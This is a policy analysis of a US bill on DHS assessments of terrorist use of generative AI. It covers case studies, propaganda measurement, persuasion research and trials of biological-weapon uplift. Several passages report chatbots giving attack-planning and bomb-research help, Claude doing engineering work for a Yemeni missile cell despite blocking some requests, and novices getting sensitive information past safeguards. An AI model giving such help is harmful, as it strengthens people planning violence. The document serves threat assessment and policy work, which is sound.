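Finally, the AI's role may be documented or only inferred, sometimes both in a single case. Anthropic's records show that a person in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 300 false news stories and 1,500 descriptions of pictures to go with them. Claude could not make the pictures, so Anthropic inferred that another company's model "probably" did. In the detective's case, a saved prompt or an account with an image generator would document how the suspect made the posters. If the detective had only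 a few pictures of fighters with six fingers, DHS should write that the suspect probably used AI or downloaded pictures that someone else had made with it.

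## Deciding which incidents count

Once an analyst trusts the facts of a case, DHS still has to decide whether it is one of the "incidents" that the bill requires the department to analyze. The bill's clause on incidents comes down to three questions:

1. Was the actor a designated foreign terrorist organization or an "individual"?
2. Did the actor use generative AI, or try to?
3. Was the purpose to spread violent extremist messages and recruit people, or to develop or deploy CBRN weapons?

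DHS has to analyze a case only if all three answers are yes. The case of the AI-made ISIS posters probably qualifies, because the suspect is an individual, an image generator made the posters, and people make recruiting posters to spread them. Even if the suspect had not yet sent them to anyone, the word "attempted" would probably cover it.

The bill's general duty adds two limits. DHS must assess threats "to the United States", and they must be threats of terrorism. If someone asked a chatbot how to make a nerve agent to kill a business partner, the answer to all three questions would be yes on a literal reading, but DHS could still leave the case out because the person has no political aim. An attack in Nigeria is harder to classify. The incident clause has no geographical limit but the general duty does, so DHS would have to judge whether the group behind the attack also threatens Americans.

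### Groups and individuals

If DHS knows which group was involved in an incident, it can easily check whether that group is on the State Department's list. The list is broader than the sponsors' examples suggest. In early 2025 the State Department added the Houthis in Yemen and eight Latin American gangs and drug cartels. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, have been on it since 2019. Anthropic described an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces. If that user worked for the Guards, DHS could say that a listed group was involved, but Anthropic did not link the account to any particular Iranian body.

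Incidents involving the cartels would be hard to classify. The cartels mostly want money, so a recruiting video they made with AI may not be "extremist." In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that called illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. A secretary who took that literally might count a cartel chemist's questions to a chatbot as an attempt to develop a chemical weapon.

The definition of a foreign terrorist organization also contains a drafting slip. Its heading is "Foreign terrorist organization", but the text below it defines only "terrorist organization". The House bill uses the shorter term by itself once, in the clause on recommendations. Scott's drafters changed that clause, so the Senate bill defines a term that it never uses on its own. This probably makes no difference, because a sensible reader would follow the heading. But a lawyer who wanted to include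 a foreign group that the State Department had not listed could argue that the longer term is undefined and keeps its ordinary meaning. Adding "foreign" to the definition would remove the ambiguity.

The word "individual" is the more important problem. Its more natural reading includes Americans with no foreign tie, but the sponsors talked almost entirely about foreign groups. In the Congressional Record, what comes closest to an exception is Pfluger's remark that the country must outmaneuver "any group or individual" who would use the technology to do harm.

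The broad reading makes more practical sense. Crozier (2026) reported on research finding that most ISIS-linked federal defendants are US citizens, and gave the example of a New York woman whom prosecutors had charged with plotting a bombing. If "individual" meant only foreigners, DHS could include American defendants only by treating them as part of ISIS. That would be hard to justify for an American who had only watched the group's videos and never spoken to anyone in it.

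But the broad reading also gives the secretary a lot of discretion over which Americans to include. In September 2025 Scott introduced a separate bill to write into law President Trump's designation of antifa as a domestic terrorist group (Office of Senator Rick Scott, *Sen. Rick Scott Leads Stop ANTIFA Act*, 2025). An American antifa network could not count as an organization under the AI bill, but DHS could still include its members as individuals, and a later administration could do the same to members of right-wing militias. Requiring a criminal charge or an actual attack before DHS includes an individual would reduce that risk, but the reports would miss some early warnings.

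### Using AI, or trying to

The second question is about what terrorists did, so it excludes most research on what chatbots would do for them. GAO's investigators got attack plans from four chatbots, but no terrorists were involved, so their tests are not incidents. A test by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that monitors how extremists use the internet, is excluded for the same reason. It put terrorism-related prompts to 27 AI models and judged that about a third gave helpful answers, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague. DHS could, and probably should, cite such tests elsewhere in the assessment.

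It is less clear whether training counts as use of AI. Sen. Rick Scott's office said that ISIS and al-Qaeda had held AI "workshops" for their members. Learning to use an image generator is arguably only preparation, but if the members made a recruiting poster as an exercise, they were already using AI to produce propaganda.

DHS would also have to decide what counts as one incident. A workshop with forty students could be one incident or forty. A suspect with two hundred posters is presumably one incident, but DHS could easily count such cases differently from year to year and produce a trend that doesn't exist.

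Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, so a person who looks up explosives may use generative AI without choosing to. Read literally, the bill doesn't exclude such searches. DHS would do better to require some sign that the person deliberately used an AI tool, such as a follow-up question. Otherwise, the report would fill up with ordinary searches.

It makes sense for the bill to count a chatbot's refusals, because they show where safeguards work. But including them would make the number of incidents a poor measure of uplift, which is how much more able a person is to do harm with an AI system than with the other means available. To assess uplift, DHS would have to examine what the AI contributed to each case.

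### The purpose missing from the list

On the third question, the bill lists two purposes, recruitment and CBRN weapons, without an "and" or an "or" between them. DHS would surely read the list as requiring only one, since almost no case would involve both.

The list leaves out planning an attack with ordinary explosives, guns, drones or missiles, which is a serious problem. Scott's office and Goldman both spoke as if the list included it. Lummis said in Scott's announcement that terrorist groups were using AI "to radicalize and plot against Americans", and Pfluger told the House that AI made it easier for them to "carry out attacks on the U.S. homeland". A senator who relied on these statements would probably assume that the bill required DHS to report on a truck bomber who had consulted a chatbot.

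Researchers treat attack planning as central to the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) doubted that AI would transform terrorism overnight but expected it to lower the barriers to planning, propaganda and recruitment. ICCT counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, though the same article also refers to twelve. Its researchers excluded propaganda and looked at how AI helped people prepare attacks. Their collection is therefore nearly the reverse of the bill's list, and DHS could leave out any plot in it that involved neither CBRN weapons nor recruitment.

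The omission will probably matter more as models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving a drone or a missile's software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what dangerous people could do with its models, built new evaluations of conventional weapons work and of finding military targets, and the company reported consistent progress on them. The tasks are simulated, but the results are consistent with Klein's experience with real users.

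### Six cases

None of the following six cases would appear in a first report covering 2027, but they show how the test works. They are not a fair sample of what DHS would find, because all six involve attacks or weapons, and an ISIS recruiting video made with AI would pass the test easily.

In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion injured six other people, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas Police Release Full Report on Cybertruck Explosion* (2025). Police said he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack, according to Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). The local sheriff called this a "game-changer". OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given only information already available on the internet and had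 warned against illegal activity. Because Livelsberger had military training, the chatbot was probably also less important to him than it would have been to a novice.

It is unclear whether the Cybertruck explosion was terrorism. Livelsberger wrote that he did not intend to kill anyone else (NBC Boston, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used generative AI*, 2025). The final police report did little to explain his motive (Bussey, *Questions grow about soldier’s Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel*, 2025). Investigators recovered a manifesto from his phone, but the Defense Department classified it. DHS might therefore have to rely on a document it could not publish to decide whether he was a terrorist.

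In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism. Bartkus had an ideological objection to bringing children into the world, and no foreign group was behind him. He passes the first question if "individual" includes Americans.

When federal authorities charged Daniel Park of Washington State with supplying material for explosives, they said that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives. Park died in custody in June 2025, before the evidence could be tested at trial. Nobody has shown publicly that Bartkus would have failed without the chatbot, and a human supplier may well have mattered more.

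In November 2025, an explosion near the Red Fort, a historic site in New Delhi, killed more than ten people. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, as McElroy (2026) reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. Al-Qaeda is on the State Department's list, but a cell can share its aims without belonging to it, in which case DHS could treat the members as individuals. The cell's use of ChatGPT also doesn't show that the answers helped. DHS would need to compare the answers with what the cell did, and Indian investigators would have most of that evidence.

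**Northern Yemen, 2025–26.** The missile cell in Anthropic's September report is the clearest evidence that AI did substantive work. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers on three weapons programs, running several copies of the model at once and giving each a role. Anthropic blocked many of their requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. It also noted that people in its weapons cases already had expertise and access to hardware, so Claude seems to have saved skilled people time and labor.

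*Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (Harisi, 2026) goes further in its headline than Anthropic, which named no group. DHS should not list the case under a designated organization without better evidence, although the Houthis are a reasonable guess because, as AsiaOne pointed out, they control most of northern Yemen. The case also falls outside the bill's list. The bill covers the deployment of chemical weapons, and a missile can in principle carry a chemical warhead, but Anthropic described no such plan.

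In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of AI use by Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement that the State Department listed as a terrorist organization in 2013. The study was based on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members said that both main factions had used AI to support their weapons work, plan operations, protect their security and review missions afterwards. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (2026) also lists logistics among the uses. The dates of these uses are uncertain.

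One faction used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026). Former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich wrote that its use of AI "remains conventional". The required analysis therefore excludes a listed group whose AI use is about the most extensive anyone has documented.

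DHS would also have trouble dating incidents from the interviews. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, wrote that former members told her they had begun using AI years ago. People who have left an armed group often can't say what year a particular chatbot conversation took place. Their memories are good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence that a given incident happened in the year under review.

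In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack motivated by an extremist ideology. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the possible planning, according to ICCT, but most of the details remain secret. DHS could record the allegation, but it could not yet say which system the teenager used, what the system answered or whether the answers changed the plan. It is also not obvious that a plan to attack a Canadian school was a threat to the United States.

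| Case | Actor | Generative AI used? | Purpose on the list? | Did the AI matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Individual, though perhaps not a terrorist | Yes | No: explosives | Probably little |
| Palm Springs | Individual | Yes, according to federal authorities | No: explosives | Unclear |
| New Delhi | Cell aligned with al-Qaeda | Yes, according to Tech Against Terrorism | No: explosives | Unclear |
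| Northern Yemen | Unnamed cell, possibly Houthi | Yes | No: missiles | Yes, but the known field test apparently failed |
| Boko Haram | Listed organization | Yes, according to former members | No: conventional fighting | Yes, by their account, with mixed results |
| Montreal | Individual | Alleged | No: school attack | Unknown |

On the public evidence, DHS would not have to analyze any of the six.

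### Whether the general duty fills the gap

Supporters of the bill can reasonably reply that the two listed purposes are only a minimum. The general duty is to assess terrorism threats "posed by the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism", with no limit on the type of weapon. A document that ignored bombings and shootings would hardly be an assessment of those threats. So the general duty arguably requires DHS to discuss conventional attacks, even if no clause requires it to analyze them case by case.

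The clauses on information sharing support this reading. They use the same broad wording, so the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to give DHS information about an AI-assisted bomb plot as well as an AI-assisted nerve agent.

This still leaves DHS a lot of discretion. A single paragraph on conventional attacks might satisfy the general duty, and a short-staffed office will naturally start with what the bill lists.

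Congress may have had a sensible reason for a short list, although the House committee didn't give one. Bomb-makers had manuals and search engines long before chatbots, so a report that covered every attacker who had asked ChatGPT a question could include many cases like Las Vegas, where the AI probably added little. But that is a better reason to ask what the AI contributed than to leave out a type of attack. It applies equally to recruiting posters, which ISIS supporters could make with ordinary design software, and not to the Yemen case, in which the AI did the work of engineers.

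The simplest fix would be to add a third item to the list, such as "plan or carry out any other act of terrorism". Without it, DHS could still choose to analyze conventional attacks, and could count them separately so that readers could compare the required categories from year to year.

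## Assessing propaganda and recruitment

DHS could easily find AI-made propaganda to analyze. ISIS, al-Qaeda and their supporters have released synthetic images, audio and videos since 2023, much of it on channels that researchers can monitor. DHS would find it much harder to tell whether the material recruits anyone.

### What the groups made and what their supporters made

Aaron Zelin told the House subcommittee in March 2025 that ISIS's media operation has several tiers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Digital Battlefield*, 2025). A central media office makes the official videos, attack claims and weekly newsletter. Members acting on their own, together with online supporters, run a second set of outlets and a translation network. Other supporters just make and post their own material. A poster made by one of these supporters is weak evidence of what ISIS itself can do, so DHS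 would need to record which tier each item came from.

The clearest official use of AI is by ISIS-K, Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. On 17 May 2024, it released a news bulletin in which an AI-generated presenter who looked local claimed an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, according to a timeline by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Four days later, a second AI-generated presenter, in Western clothes, announced a bombing in Kandahar.

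Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen may have started using AI earlier. In late 2023 it revived *Inspire*, the magazine whose instructions guided the Boston Marathon bombers, as a 45-minute video on making and hiding bombs. The narrator's voice was probably synthetic, according to SITE Intelligence Group's *Extremist Movements are Thriving as AI Tech Proliferates* (2024). The instructions came from an old issue, so AI's known contribution was the voice.

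In *Making nightmares into reality*, Klepper (2025) reported for the Associated Press that SITE's researchers also found that ISIS had made fake recordings of its own leaders reciting scripture and used AI to translate messages quickly. ICSVE, a research center on violent extremism, described ISIS supporters arguing over whether Islam allows the voices of "disbelievers" to recite scripture.

Supporters have been at least as active. On 27 March 2024, five days after ISIS gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall, a video called "Harvest News" appeared in an ISIS chat venue with thousands of members. Its AI-generated presenter, dressed as a war correspondent, read out an official ISIS report word for word. Five more episodes had followed by 17 May. An al-Qaeda supporter marked an anniversary of 9/11 with an AI-generated picture of a nuclear explosion in New York and told readers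 it had been easy to make.

Researchers sometimes disagree about who made a piece of propaganda. One GNET article credits ISIS-K with AI bulletins in both March and May 2024, but GNET's timeline attributes the March ones to a supporter. The timeline is probably right, because it is more specific and fits SITE's account. If so, a supporter used the format first and an official branch adopted it about seven weeks later. An assessment that didn't separate supporters from official branches would miss this.

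### The AI "workshops"

Sen. Rick Scott's office gave no source for the sentence about ISIS and al-Qaeda's AI "workshops" in its announcement. Rep. August Pfluger had used the identical sentence in remarks in September 2025, which appear in his office's *Rep. Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Advanced by House Committee*. A later release from his office placed the sentence directly after a summary of what the March 2025 hearing had "found", so readers would naturally assume that a witness had said it.

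According to the hearing transcript, no witness described the workshops. Klepper repeated the claim in December 2025, writing that House members had learned of the workshops at "a recent hearing", but did not specify which one. Someone may have described them at a later hearing, but Pfluger was already making the claim in September.

The original source is probably an announcement of 9 February 2024 in which the Islamic Media Cooperation Council, a media group aligned with al-Qaeda, advertised an "artificial intelligence workshop" on using AI software, mainly for media work. SITE Intelligence Group reported the announcement but not whether the workshop took place. The *Washington Post*, in a report copied by the AI Incident Database, likewise wrote that the group had announced it would start hosting workshops online.

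Within days, the group and a partner released a 50-page Arabic training guide to chatbots, but it was only a translation of four English articles from the internet, according to MEMRI's *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots* (2024). The same outlet had earlier translated guides to antivirus software.

The evidence on ISIS is weaker. GNET wrote that ISIS-K "explored" online AI courses for its propagandists in 2023, and The Soufan Center (2024) described a 2023 ISIS guide to using generative AI securely, but neither the courses nor the guide was a workshop.

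Scott's claim therefore has some basis, but the public evidence supports only a weaker version, that a media group aligned with al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop and that ISIS-K looked into AI courses. If DHS repeated Scott's version in an official assessment, later writers would probably cite it as confirmed.

### What the witnesses told Congress

Daveed Gartenstein-Ross gave the strongest warning at the March hearing. He argued that terrorists usually fail with a new technology at first, then experiment and improve, as they did with social media and drones. He said AI could produce "hyper-personalized extremist content" and run chatbots that talk to recruits. He called these threats "real today" but gave no figures and no example of a group using such a chatbot. His written testimony was instead about attackers who mix several ideologies.

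Zelin was more cautious, writing that followers had mainly used AI to make graphics they would previously have made in Photoshop, and that there was little evidence that jihadists had used it "to deadly ends". He still thought it mattered that people no longer needed design skills, because making propaganda draws them deeper into the ideology. On this view, propaganda could affect the person who made it even if nobody else saw it.

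Zelin gave figures for other technologies but not for AI. His database of ISIS activity included 36 arrest cases worldwide since 2015 that involved jihadists' use of cryptocurrency, 13 of them in 2024, and 15 cases since 2023 in which the suspect had watched or shared ISIS propaganda on TikTok. DHS would need to find out whether AI cases were very rare or had not been recorded.

Kurt Braddock, who studies persuasion, told the subcommittee that straightforward propaganda from a well-defined group plays only a limited role in radicalizing Americans to violence. He said people more often put together their own mix of beliefs from social media, partly because of what the platforms recommend. He added in writing that most people who adopt extremist beliefs never support or commit violence. The fourth witness, Daniel Flesch, spoke about Hamas and campus protests and did not discuss AI.

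Pfluger later said the subcommittee had "found" that terrorist groups use AI to make highly convincing videos of fabricated events. That goes further than the testimony. Gartenstein-Ross said AI could make deepfake recruitment videos, but nobody described a real one. In March 2026, Pfluger asked GAO to examine what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorism (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The request was sensible, and it suggests that the hearing had not settled the matter.

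### Three different quantities

The bill covers spreading messages and recruiting people in a single clause. To assess both, DHS would have to measure how much AI-made propaganda exists, how many people see it, and whether it changes what anyone does. A large figure for one of these doesn't imply a large figure for the others, since someone could use AI to make 200 ISIS posters in an afternoon but get only eleven views and recruit nobody.

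Researchers have mostly measured propaganda, not recruitment. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism said it had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels. That figure is now out of date, since the tools are much better and far more people use them. It also counted only AI-generated items, so it didn't show what share of propaganda was AI-made.

More recent work mostly describes the material without counting it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes younger supporters who have embraced AI-made content ("slop" is slang for cheap AI output). Europol's 2025 terrorism report counted 58 attacks and 449 arrests in the European Union during 2024. It also warned about AI propaganda but gave no comparable figure for it.

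Reach is harder to measure. The "Harvest News" chat venue had thousands of members, so its first audience was at most that large, and some members were presumably researchers and police. Copies may have reached many more people. Only the platforms know how many accounts played a video and for how long, and on encrypted services even they may not.

Evidence about conduct is the scarcest, and enthusiasm is easily mistaken for it. SITE quoted fans of a neo-Nazi video maker who had used AI to make the actress Emma Watson appear to read from *Mein Kampf*. One called the series "life changing". But these fans were already watching the maker's livestream, and praising a video doesn't show that someone will commit an attack. The maker also said he wasn't trying to fool anyone, and SITE thought the supporters behind "Harvest News" weren't either. The House committee's worry that people can't tell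 AI videos from real footage therefore covers only part of the problem, because a labeled fake can still amuse people and attract them to a movement.

### What persuasion experiments can show

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot turns people into terrorists. They have tested AI on propaganda and political opinions instead, and it is clearly persuasive.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues published the closest match in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new articles making the same points. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24% agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's writing is far worse than that of current models, but its articles were about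 as persuasive as the human propagandists' when a person improved the instructions or threw out the weakest articles.

Conversation seems to persuade people more than fixed text does. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A chat moved opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a short written message. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, but tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is unlikely to deter ISIS from using them.

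The finding on tailoring is somewhat reassuring, given Gartenstein-Ross's warning about personalized content, but the evidence is mixed. In a smaller study of 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 clearly outperformed human debaters when it had details such as its opponent's age and politics.

Chatbots can also weaken extreme beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

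These results carry over to the early part of recruitment, in which someone comes to see a group's cause more favorably. They are much weaker evidence about whether someone will turn to violence. The participants were paid for their attention, whereas most people scroll past propaganda. Participants also risked nothing by changing a survey answer, while joining ISIS can lead to prison or death.

Recruiters also do more than argue. Gartenstein-Ross told the subcommittee that they look for susceptible people and build relationships with them, and that ISIS handlers have stayed in encrypted contact with attackers right up to the attack. A chatbot that could imitate such a handler would be a serious development because it could talk to thousands of people at once. One warning sign is the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after exchanging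 thousands of messages with an AI companion that encouraged him. No terrorist group had built that chatbot, and he might have broken in without it.

### Has AI changed much?

One reason to think AI has changed terrorist propaganda and recruitment little is that ISIS's propagandists were already capable without it. In his testimony, Zelin named outlets that translated ISIS material into 17 languages, and he noted that the group had covered even more at its height a decade earlier, long before ChatGPT. The attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 14 people, closely matched advice in an ISIS magazine from November 2016. The attacker may never have read that advice, but Zelin's account of the attack doesn't mention AI-made propaganda.

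Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, criticized analysts for being too quick to treat terrorists as brilliant innovators, although they accept that extremists misuse AI. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who now runs a cybersecurity firm, told Klepper in December 2025 that militant groups still regarded the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational", but his assessment is already a little dated.

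AI has, however, reduced the work needed to produce propaganda. SITE estimated that one person could now do in hours what had taken a team of writers, editors and translators weeks or months. A July 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that AI would make terrorism cheaper, faster and easier without creating new kinds of it, according to Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist organizations using AI?").

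AI helps propagandists most where a lack of money or skill had held them back. An English-speaking ISIS supporter already had plenty to read in 2015, so another thousand English posters may add almost nothing. AI could make more difference in smaller languages. Zelin warned that platforms moderate African and Central Asian languages far less well than English or Arabic. If AI lets one supporter produce fluent Hausa or Tajik videos every day, more of them will reach people before anyone takes them down.

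On production, the stronger argument is that AI lowers costs. But inexpensive propaganda still has to compete for attention, and nobody has publicly shown that AI-made material has increased the number of recruits. Hardly anyone has studied this systematically, though, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no effect.

### What a good yearly measure would look like

To estimate how much propaganda is made with AI, DHS could choose a fixed set of channels, draw a random sample of their posts each year and have analysts judge which were AI-made. The sample wouldn't need to be huge. If 20% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts were AI-made, the true share for those channels would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%, apart from analysts' errors in spotting AI. DHS should report official and supporter material separately, count each item once however often people repost it,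 and add a few new channels each year as supporters move.

A bad measure would count whatever analysts happened to find. Suppose that the amount of AI propaganda stayed the same for two years but DHS bought better detection software:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posters online | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the software catches | 20% | 60% |
| AI-made posters in the report | 200 | 600 |

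Readers would wrongly conclude that the number had tripled. The report could also undercount, since better image generators no longer give people six fingers and detectors may start to miss their images. DHS could guard against both errors by keeping the first year's posts and running the new software on them too. If it then found 600 posters in each year, it would know that only the detection had changed.

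Even an accurate count of AI-made propaganda will become less useful, because ordinary editing and translation programs now have AI built in and nearly all propaganda may soon be partly AI-made. DHS should therefore record what the AI did, for example whether it translated an old speech or held a conversation with a recruit.

To measure reach, DHS could ask platforms how many accounts had viewed the sampled items, and compare AI-made items with others from the same channels. If a company refuses, DHS should leave the figure blank, because a channel's membership is a poor substitute for views.

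Criminal cases are the most practical source on conduct. Pfluger told the March hearing that more than 50 indictments between April 2021 and January 2025 had accused people of supporting foreign terrorist groups or planning attacks for them. That is about 13 a year, few enough for one analyst to read every file. The analyst could note what propaganda each defendant had seen, whether AI had made it, and whether they saw it before or after deciding to act. The analyst should also record older material, such as the 2016 magazine, or AI will look important only because nobody recorded anything else.

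Thirteen cases a year are too few to establish a trend, and people who get caught may differ from those who don't. The files could still include a defendant whom an AI-made video or chatbot demonstrably helped recruit. If they don't, DHS should say so in the assessment and state how many files it read.

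## Assessing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

DHS could fill a report with examples of AI-made propaganda, but in most years it would probably know of very few terrorists who had asked AI for help with CBRN weapons. The bill covers incidents in which someone used or tried to use generative AI to "enhance the ability" to develop or deploy these weapons. To judge whether AI enhanced anyone's ability, DHS would have to estimate what that person could have done without it.

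### What uplift means

Researchers call the difference uplift. For a weapon, the simplest definition is a subtraction:

*uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI*

In its September report, Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. A person without AI still has search engines, textbooks and videos. This definition works for hacking, where victims can be counted, but not for weapons that nobody has built yet.

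Suppose three people want to make the same weapon, and each would have a 2% chance of succeeding without AI. All figures in this example are invented.

| Person | What the chatbot did | Chance with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refused | 2% | None |
| B | Answered in full, but only repeated a textbook | 2% | None |
| C | Answered in full and corrected a mistake that would have ruined the attempt | 5% | 3 percentage points |

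DHS might have to analyze all three cases because the bill covers attempts, but only C became more dangerous. The chat records would show that A got nothing from this chatbot, though A might have tried another. B's and C's records could look equally alarming. To tell the two cases apart, DHS would need a specialist to check the chatbot's answers and investigators to establish what each person already knew and what they did next.

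Many studies instead report uplift as a ratio. C's chance of success was 2.5 times what it would have been otherwise, which sounds worse than a rise of three percentage points. A ratio can also make a trivial change look large, since going from one in a million to four in a million is a fourfold rise.

Even a perfect investigation of C would not reveal the 2% or the 5%, because one person either succeeds or fails. Researchers estimate such figures by giving AI to one group, withholding it from another and comparing the results.

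### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest public test of hands-on work, which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that imitate the process of making a virus, using a harmless one.

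Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

AI may still have helped a little. People who had it usually got further before they failed, and 69% of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

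The tasks were much harder than almost anyone expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose forecasts were 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

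AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had at most half an hour per question, so the comparison was not quite fair. The groups were also small. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, and 47 people with one did the coding tasks.

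The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Novices will probably get more out of AI as they learn to use it, even if the models don't improve. Almost 90% of the novices said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

The two results are compatible, because solving a problem on a screen is different from making an experiment work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, also concluded that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It added that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Consistent with this, Anthropic's own tests found that biologists with doctorates who had a 2026 Claude model wrote better plans than those with only the internet, though the graders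 judged none fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of trained people in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because a terrorist group that wanted such a weapon would presumably look for a biologist.

### The choice of comparison

Developers run smaller trials before they release a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it reviewed, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in a similar way in early 2024.

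Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's model Beam gave a novice more help with a plan than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. The result wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has only just begun laboratory trials.

A comparison with Kimi K3 makes sense for a company deciding whether releasing a new model would add to the danger, but it would be a poor basis for a national threat assessment. If Kimi K3 already gave terrorists a lot of help, a new model could show no uplift over it even though both made an attack much easier than it was before chatbots. DHS should state the baseline for every uplift figure it cites, and that baseline should normally be people working without AI.

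### Hands-on skill, materials and equipment

Skeptics argue that the hard part of making a biological weapon is physical. Epoch AI, a research group, found that developers' tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks and do not provide strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to make one. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to start with a sound account of how AI would increase the risk and then test that account robustly.

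History partly supports the skeptics. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

On the other side, Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people lump very different skills together. They write that a novice can learn basic laboratory technique in weeks, while the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but think the simplest routes to harm don't require it. The disagreement is largely about that last claim, which is hard to settle in public because the evidence would be dangerous.

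The results of the Massachusetts trial partly support each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which researchers had expected to depend on personal teaching. But hardly anyone finished the harder tasks.

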